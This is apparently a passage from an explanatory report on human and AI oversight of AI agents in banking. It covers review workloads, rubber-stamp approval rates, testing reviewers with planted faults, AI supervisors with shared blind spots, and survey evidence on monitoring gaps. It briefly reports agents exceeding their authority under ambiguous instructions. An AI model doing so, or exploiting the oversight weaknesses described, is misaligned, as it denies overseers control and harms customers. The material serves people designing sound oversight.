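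The paper considers the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions within a plan already under way. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents change. The coding experiment gives the objection some support. Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after the researchers showed them how their first solutions had fared. Practice with the format may explain part of the gain, and participants' confidence was no more reliable in the second round. But the result suggests that people can improve if they find out what they missed, and reviewers rarely find out.

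A second objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. According to the paper, they would solve part of it, but a clearer log doesn't help a reviewer who is too tired to read it. The paper recommends changing both the software and the working day. For example, a reviewer might record her own decision before seeing the agent's, and employers might schedule breaks, rotate staff between tasks and have them regularly do the work without AI.

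The bank has enough staff time for reviewers to settle some disputes without the agent's help. If each of six reviewers settled five a week, at half an hour each, the work would take 15 staff hours a week. The bank would also have some practised staff for the days when it has to stop the agent.

### What review costs

The review workload depends as much on the time each review takes as on the number of cases. If the bank escalates 5% of its 2,000 daily disputes and staff spend six minutes on each, the reviews take 10 staff hours a day. At 20% they take 40 hours, the work of five or six people. The earlier estimates of 20 and 80 hours allowed 12 minutes for each case. Halving the time saves money only if reviewers still find the faults. The bank needs to measure whether they do.

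Escalating more cases can let more errors through. Suppose the 100 most doubtful disputes contain ten of the day's 20 serious errors, and the next 300 contain four more. Reviewers who catch 80% of errors in the first 100 stop eight of them. If the bank escalates all 400 without adding reviewers, and the heavier workload lowers the share they catch to 55%, they will stop fewer than eight of the 14.

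Two agents with almost the same accuracy can need very different amounts of review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. At the bank's volume and six minutes a case, that would be 78 hours of review a day compared with 59. One likely reason for such a gap is that some systems are better at signalling which of their answers are doubtful.

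*Where AI agents pay off*, an article from the consulting firm McKinsey, estimates that human oversight makes up 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of an AI agent doing a customer-service task in banking. Tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for, make up another 20% to 25%. The article uses prices as of early July 2026. The oversight estimate is widely repeated, for example in The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, an opinion piece by an executive at the database company MongoDB.

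The estimate leaves out fixed costs, such as cloud infrastructure and the data scientists who maintain the agent. McKinsey counts these separately, so oversight's share of the total cost is lower than 70%. McKinsey attributes its figures to its own analysis and client work, and the article describes no sample or method. For a different task, signing up new bank customers, McKinsey expects risk and business experts to review 10% to 20% of the agent's runs. At that rate, reviewers would check 200 to 400 of the bank's disputes a day.

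Oversight's share of variable costs can rise without the bank reviewing any more cases, so a high share doesn't show that it reviews too much. For example, if oversight accounts for 75% of these costs and tokens for 25%, halving the price of tokens raises oversight's share to 86%. The opinion piece suggests a better test, which is whether the bank can name the risk that each human checkpoint reduces. It accepts that some checkpoints may be worth keeping for accountability even if reviewers rarely intervene.

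### Why a high approval rate proves little

A reviewer who approves 98% of an agent's proposals may be checking a very good agent carefully or a poor one carelessly. The table shows both cases for 1,000 proposals, assuming that reviewers approve every sound proposal.

| | Good agent, careful reviewer | Poor agent, inattentive reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty proposals | 20 | 100 |
| Share of faults the reviewer rejects | 100% | 20% |
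| Proposals rejected | 20 | 20 |
| Approval rate | 98% | 98% |
| Faulty actions that go ahead | 0 | 80 |

The rejection rate is the agent's fault rate multiplied by the share of faults the reviewer catches. The bank observes only the rejection rate, so it can't work out either of the other two numbers without further evidence.

In its June draft, the Financial Stability Board advised firms to investigate staff who consistently approve an agent's recommendations without changing them, a habit it called "rubber-stamping". It also advised investigating patterns of overrides that suggest the agent is badly misaligned with what the firm wants, though neither pattern proves that someone is at fault.

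Mitchell and colleagues suggest further signs of fading attention: reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, complicated cases take no longer than simple ones, reviewers disagree with the agent less often, or they stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. Each sign also has an innocent explanation, since reviewers get faster with experience and have less to reject as the agent improves.

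Counting clicks would be even less useful. In the coding experiment, neither typing speed nor cursor movement distinguished people who caught a silent defect from those who missed it. Those who caught it spent 62% of the time not typing, compared with 43% for the others, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. A bank that rewarded visible activity could discourage the careful review it wants.

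### Testing reviewers with planted faults

The bank can measure reviewers' attention directly by giving them cases it knows are faulty. Mitchell and colleagues call these "canaries". The bank copies completed cases and inserts one fault into each, such as a refusal without a reason or a refund despite a signed delivery receipt. It then mixes the copies into the normal queue and counts how many faults the reviewers report.

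Planted cases should not affect anyone outside the bank, so software must prevent a planted refund from reaching the payment system even if a reviewer approves it. The bank also has to exclude planted cases from the agent's error rate, because two planted faults in a day's 200 reviews would double a true rate of 1%.

Suppose reviewers catch 24 of 30 planted faults, or 80%. A sample this small leaves a lot of uncertainty. The Wilson interval, a standard range for a proportion, is:

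(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here *p* is the share caught, *n* is the number of planted faults, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. If reviewers catch 24 of 30 faults, the interval runs from about 63% to 90%, so they could be missing one fault in ten or more than one in three. If they then caught only 18 of the next 30, the drop could be due to chance. If they catch 240 of 300, the interval narrows to between 75% and 84%.

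The result also helps correct the estimate of the agent's error rate. If reviewers find serious errors in 1.5% of random cases and catch 80% of those present, the true rate is about 1.9%. Uncertainty about the reviewers' catch rate alone means it could be from 1.7% to 2.4%. This assumes that reviewers don't report errors in sound cases. To check that, the bank should include some cases that specialists have already agreed are sound. Without them, a reviewer who rejected every case would get a perfect score.

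The total can hide a serious weakness. Reviewers who caught 24 of 30 planted faults might have found all 20 letters that gave no reason but only four of the ten wrongful refusals. The bank should plant more of the faults that harm customers most and report the catch rate for each type separately. It should also include subtle faults from real cases, since obvious ones would make the reviewers look better than they are.

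Planting too many faults would skew the results, because reviewers catch a larger share of faults when faults are common. Planting 20 a day in a sample of 200 would make errors about 11 times as frequent as usual. Planting two a day would double the usual number but affect how reviewers work much less. At that pace, the bank would collect 30 results in 15 days and 300 in five months.

Planted cases can also show whether a rejection has any effect. Jarmak distinguishes an effective gate from an advisory review, which can record a rejection without blocking the action. When a reviewer rejects a planted refund, the bank should confirm that the real system would have blocked it.

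The bank should tell staff that it runs these tests, but not which cases are planted. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who misses faults could be given a break, a change of task or retraining. They warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that an employer might later reuse the data to judge performance. Small samples would make such judgments unfair. If six reviewers share 30 planted faults, each gets five, and a reviewer who normally catches 80% has a 26% chance of catching three or fewer.

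### AI help for reviewers

An AI reviewer can read every case without boredom affecting its work. With the judge model described earlier, staff could find 18 of the day's 20 serious errors by reading its 77 flags. In its draft, the Financial Stability Board accepts that firms may sometimes need AI to carry out monitoring, although firms and their staff remain accountable for the results.

AI can also intervene while an agent is working. *ReplayRCA* (2026) tested five AI supervisors on 87 recorded runs, 25 of which had succeeded. The researchers replayed each run with the supervisor's intervention and scored how much damage it prevented, minus a penalty for interruptions. The best two, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored 29.1 and 27.5 points, and the other three scored at least six points lower. Most supervisors rarely raised false alarms, but GPT-6 Luna raised them on eight of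 the 25 successful runs. Those interruptions did little harm because the agent usually still completed its task. At a bank, though, a needless interruption could delay a refund that a customer needs for rent.

The main objection is that an AI reviewer may have the same blind spots as the agent. If both misread photographed receipts, the reviewer will approve the agent's mistaken refusals. The test in which six judge models together did no better than the best one gives this objection some support. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) also cites a benchmark in which automated permission systems missed some cases of agents exceeding their authority when the instructions were deliberately ambiguous.

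A human reviewer who relies on an agent's account of what it did can share the agent's blind spots. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) reports three studies of a web-browsing agent, each with 12 participants. In the first, participants asked the agent whether annual aquarium passes would save a family money. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them found the correct answer.

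In the second study, participants used different summaries to judge finished answers. They recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a cited explanation, and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between summaries, so the comparison is rough. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable. The researchers had prepared the summaries from the agent's own record, so a requirement wrongly recorded as met also appeared as met in the summary.

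Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then built a new display around requirements and assumptions. In the third study, participants found errors faster with it, so a bank that measured only review time would have considered it a success. But participants' overall accuracy was not meaningfully better, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

None of these studies measured how often an AI reviewer and an agent fail on the same cases, although this largely determines how useful the AI reviewer is. Suppose a person and an AI reviewer each miss 20% of serious errors. Together they will miss 4% if their misses are independent, but 20% if they miss the same cases. The pair could do worse than the person alone if she stops looking once the AI has found nothing. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments in which people and AI together performed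 worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

The bank can make shared mistakes less likely by choosing an AI reviewer built on a different model from the agent's and giving it the original records instead of the agent's explanation. Staff should record their own decision before they see the AI's view, at least in serious cases. The bank can then test the arrangement by showing reviewers the AI's findings on a random half of its planted faults. With 150 faults in each half, it would have roughly a 70% chance of detecting an improvement in the catch rate from 80% to 90%. If the AI's help makes no difference, reviewers should keep reading those cases without it.

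## What institutions do in practice

The invented bank knows its agent's error rate and how many faults its reviewers miss. Outsiders know far less about real institutions. Surveys rely on firms' descriptions of their own controls, supervisors inspect firms but rarely name them, and only a few operators have published results.

### The October 2026 survey

The best evidence on British finance is *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey that the Bank of England ran with the FCA and published on 26 October. It drew responses from 196 banks, insurers, investment firms and other companies, but only 105 completed the full version with detailed questions about agents, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). Of those 105, 80% (about 84 firms) had deployed agents and another 14% planned to do so within a year. The 80% figure can't be applied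 to all 196 respondents or to the whole sector.

Most of these agents help people make decisions. The table gives approximate numbers of firms, calculated from the survey's percentages. A firm can appear in more than one row.

| What the firm's agents do | Share of the 105 firms | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Support decisions that people make | 80% | 84 |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% | 48 |
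| Act alone, but need approval for certain actions | 22% | 23 |
| Start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time | 2% | 2 |

The card-dispute agent would probably belong in the third row, because it needs approval for refunds above £200. Far fewer firms use agents for work like deciding disputes and paying refunds than give agents that level of autonomy. Even counting plans for the coming year, no more than 9% of firms expected to use agents for sensitive activities such as initiating payments or approving customer outcomes. Automated messages to customers are more common, at 16% of firms now and 34% including planned use, so unclear letters may affect customers at many firms before misdirected refunds do.

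In DIGIT, 94% of firms reported having firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring. Similar shares reported periodic reviews and tests for data leaks. If 80% of firms have agents and half of all firms lack ongoing monitoring, at least 30% of firms, or about 32, must have agents without such monitoring.

That calculation uses the survey's sense of "monitoring", which may not include checking how agents treat customers. Legal 500 describes the finding as a comparison between data-risk controls before deployment and monitoring afterwards. A bank could monitor carefully for leaks of customer data without ever checking whether its agent refunds the right people.

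Firms also understand third-party systems less well than their own. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that 77% relied on deep technical understanding for systems they had developed, and 24% did for third-party systems. According to Legal 500, 81% relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts for highly material third-party systems, although these are a weak substitute for a firm's own tests.

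Percentages of firms can also give a misleading picture of how many customers are exposed, because the survey counts a large bank without monitoring the same as a small broker without it. Lewis Silkin notes that ten respondents accounted for 43% of all reported AI systems and 62% of the highly material ones.

The results are also only partly comparable with earlier surveys. The share of respondents using AI rose from 75% in 2024 to 86% in the 2026 survey, but the mix of firms and the scope of the questions changed. The 2024 survey covered 118 firms. The 2026 survey was voluntary (Burges Salmon, *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*, 2026), so firms interested in AI may have been more likely to answer.

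The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) found that 2% of AI use cases were fully autonomous. The 2026 figure is also 2%, but it is a share of firms, so the match doesn't show that autonomy has stayed the same. A firm with one autonomous agent among 100 AI systems would count in full towards the 2026 figure, but only one of its 100 systems would count as autonomous in the 2024 figure.

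### Surveys linked to companies that sell AI

Three other surveys cover more countries or sectors, but all have links to companies that sell AI products or advice. IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026) reports on a survey by FT Longitude and the software companies SAS and Microsoft of 300 banking leaders in 31 countries. Only 19% had real-time monitoring for drift in their AI models, and 42% had no defined kill switch for models that crossed preset boundaries.

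The first figure probably understates how common monitoring is. A bank that reviewed 200 random cases every day and ran a cumulative sum on the results could detect a serious decline in two days, but it would have to report no real-time monitoring. The lack of kill switches is more worrying, because a bank can define one without solving a difficult measurement problem.

The consultancy EY and Oxford Economics surveyed 1,754 business and government leaders. In EY's *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026), 52% said they applied live monitoring to most or all of their agents, and 65% said they could immediately halt an agent or revoke its access.

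Almost every organisation in EY's survey (99%) reported an agent problem or near miss in the past year that needed intervention or repair. This figure is weak evidence of harm, because EY included errors that controls had blocked and did not measure severity. For example, the card-dispute bank would count towards the 99% if its software stopped a single payment to the wrong account.

Only 6% of organisations said that they could monitor most or all of their agents, detect their errors and recover from them. Within this group, 77% of those that reported incorrect actions had stopped every one before it took effect, compared with 62% among other organisations that reported them. EY cautions that this is a correlation. The 62% may also be too high, since an organisation with poor monitoring may not know about errors that got through.

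Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026) covers a survey of 3,600 decision-makers at large companies in seven sectors, including healthcare. Among companies that had deployed or expanded AI quickly, 25% reported losing visibility, control or agent permissions. Of all respondents, 37% thought AI had made it unclear who owned a decision. Either problem would make staff slower to restrict an agent, because they would first have to work out what it could do or who was allowed to stop it.

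These surveys suggest far more autonomy than the British one. In the survey that Help Net Security reports, 59% said their conversational AI and virtual agents could work within set rules without routine review or finish whole processes without approval. The nearest British figure is the 46% of firms whose agents carry out actions within predefined rules, rather than the 2% with broad autonomy. Different definitions may not explain the whole gap. In EY's survey, 21% of organisations let agents initiate financial transactions, more than twice the highest share that British firms expected for such activities. But EY's respondents came from many sectors, and a transaction could be an order for office supplies or a refund to a customer.

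### What the FCA saw inside firms

The FCA can check what firms say against what it finds when it supervises or works with them. On 19 October 2026 it published examples of good practice and areas for improvement in financial firms' use of AI. It drew these from supervision, meetings with industry and its AI Lab, which includes AI Live Testing, a service that supports firms testing AI for use in real markets. The publication creates no new regulatory expectations (Mondaq, *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services*, 2026) and leaves firms to decide what is proportionate to their own risks.

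The FCA encourages firms to keep inventories of their AI agents so that they can monitor and manage them, according to Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026). It also wants firms to settle accountability, escalation routes and compliance controls before deployment. A bank can't evaluate an agent it doesn't know it has, and gaps in inventories may be common. In the survey by FT Longitude, SAS and Microsoft, 92% of respondents said that at least one language model at their institution had been developed or was operating outside formal governance. A useful entry for the card-dispute agent would list its owner, its current version, the actions it may take without approval and the date of its last evaluation.

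According to Lewis Silkin, the regulator also warned that firms may rely too heavily on manual checks while faults in the model or its governance remain, and that oversight can become a box-ticking exercise. This agrees with the experiments on reviewers, in which people missed many faults that had not been flagged. Greenberg Traurig's *AI In UK Financial Services* (2026) lists trained oversight staff, ongoing monitoring and clear escalation routes among the FCA's examples of good practice.

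*FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that some firms had not adapted their monitoring as their systems changed, and that others had added governance only after deployment. Outdated monitoring may be harder to notice than late governance, because the dashboards still work. If the card-dispute agent at first only decided refunds and later also wrote letters, its refund scores could stay high while nobody checked the letters.

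Two of the examples concern problems the invented bank also faces. One firm kept a live list of signs of vulnerability, which its chatbot used to identify customers who might need a human adviser. Staff can inspect and update such a list, but it can't include every way a customer might reveal a bereavement or a debt. The FCA separately warned firms against relying too heavily on language models to identify vulnerability without suitable tests and safeguards.

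The other firm used AI to improve its replies to complaints and tested the new wording on a sample of consumers before introducing it. Greenberg Traurig reports that the consumers found the new wording clearer, whereas some firms had assumed that their AI's output was clear. Testing a refusal letter on consumers is better than only checking that it contains a reason, because it can contain a reason that consumers don't understand.

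These examples show what can go wrong, but none of the accounts includes the number of firms that shared a weakness, so outdated monitoring could be a problem at two firms or 50. The accounts also don't include AI Live Testing results for individual systems, such as an error rate or a failed test that delayed a launch. Interest in testing is growing. According to Legal 500, the FCA told Parliament's Treasury Committee in October that applications to its AI Lab and Supercharged Sandbox had risen by about 50% in a year and included several pilots of payments by agents.

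In November the FCA launched the AI Spotlight Observatory, an online collection of AI use cases from more than 200 organisations. A bank could use it to find organisations building similar agents, but the launch announcement mentions no data on how well those agents perform.

### Firms' own accounts

In late 2025 the Bank of England held three roundtables on AI, one for challenger banks and larger banks focused on Britain, one for global banks and one for insurers. Participants could repeat what they heard but not attribute it. The Bank's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that several participants said their usual way of validating models would not be sustainable as generative AI and agents spread. That approach focuses on how a model turns inputs into outputs, which they considered unworkable for increasingly complex systems. Participants also questioned whether a person could remain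 in the loop. Several wanted more testing and monitoring of outcomes, along with guardrails around the whole system.

Firms at the Alan Turing Institute's April workshop had plenty of metrics but little clarity about which outcomes were acceptable. More monitoring may not be enough for firms like these, because they could monitor outcomes every day without knowing when to intervene.

Some participants in the Bank of England's roundtables asked supervisors to share examples of good and bad practice, and the FCA did so the following October. Most participants saw no need yet for detailed rules on AI. Firms have an interest in avoiding such rules, but their comments on validation were less self-serving because they admitted that a control they depended on was becoming less useful.

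Published accounts usually give more detail about uses than results. The technology trade body techUK says its *Agents of Change* (2026) documents live deployments in areas such as fraud, insurance and payments, and names behavioural drift as one of the challenges firms are working through. The companies in Singapore's SAFR trials also described their uses, but the published accounts of those trials gave no error rates.

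### Klarna's customer-service assistant

Klarna, a Swedish payments company with a banking licence, has released more figures than most institutions. In February 2024 it announced that its AI assistant, whose work included refunds and returns, had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, or two-thirds of its customer-service chats. Klarna said that customers now resolved their requests in under two minutes instead of 11, that repeat enquiries had fallen by 25%, and that customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human staff.

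None of these measures shows whether the assistant made the right decisions. Repeat enquiries fall when customers get what they need, but also when they give up. Klarna did not say what share of refund decisions were wrong, or what result would have made it restrict the assistant.

In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people so that customers could always speak to a human. This is a rare public example of an operator intervening because of quality, but other banks can't learn what warning signs to look for without the measurements behind the decision.

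### A safety check in Kenyan clinics

The fuller example is AI Consult, a tool that checks clinicians' decisions during a patient's visit. Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, worked on it with OpenAI. The clinician decides on the treatment, so AI Consult is not an agent in the sense used here. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how the tool works and what happened when clinicians used it.

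The tool shows green if it finds no concern, yellow for a possible concern and red for a safety problem that the clinician must look at before continuing. Like tolerance bands, each colour has a fixed response, but the colours apply to one patient's care rather than an error rate.

The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics and compared clinicians who had the tool with others who did not. Independent physicians rated a sample of the visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. Patient-reported recovery did not differ significantly between the groups, so the evidence for better decisions is stronger than for better health. The independent ratings are especially important because OpenAI staff were among the researchers and the tool used OpenAI's model.

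Penda also measured whether clinicians acted on the warnings by tracking the share of visits in which the tool's last check was still red. At first this was more than a third, even among clinicians who could see the warnings. It fell to about a fifth after Penda arranged peer coaching and gave clinicians feedback on their use of the tool. The card-dispute bank could similarly count how often staff approve a refund despite a warning about the evidence. A high figure could mean that staff ignore good warnings or that the warnings are poor, so independent reviewers would have to read some of the cases.

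### Figures that firms do not publish

None of these surveys, supervisors' examples or firms' accounts gives the serious error rate of a named bank's or insurer's agent. They also omit:

- the limits that lead to an investigation or a restriction
- the number of alarms, and how many were false
- how often the firm suspended an agent, and for how long
- how many customers an agent harmed and the firm compensated
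- the share of planted faults that reviewers caught.

Surveys can't fill this gap if they cover only whether a control exists. A firm whose monitoring has never triggered an alert and a firm that restricts its agent every month would both report that they monitor their agents.

Firms have some good reasons for secrecy. If the bank revealed that a third refund in 90 days flags a customer's claim, fraudsters would stop at two. Publishing error rates could also reward careless measurement. Suppose two banks' agents each make serious errors in 1% of cases, but one bank's reviewers catch 80% of them and the other's catch 40%. The careful bank would report 0.8% and the careless one 0.4%, so customers might move to the careless bank even though its agent makes errors just as often.

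Publishing combined figures for many firms would avoid most of these problems. A regulator could collect error rates under one definition, along with the results of planted-fault tests, and publish the range without naming firms or revealing their alarm limits. The FCA's plan to extend incident reporting to significant AI failures and near misses could supply some of this data, but only if firms also report how many cases their agents handled, because ten near misses by the card-dispute agent would be much more worrying in a day than in a year.
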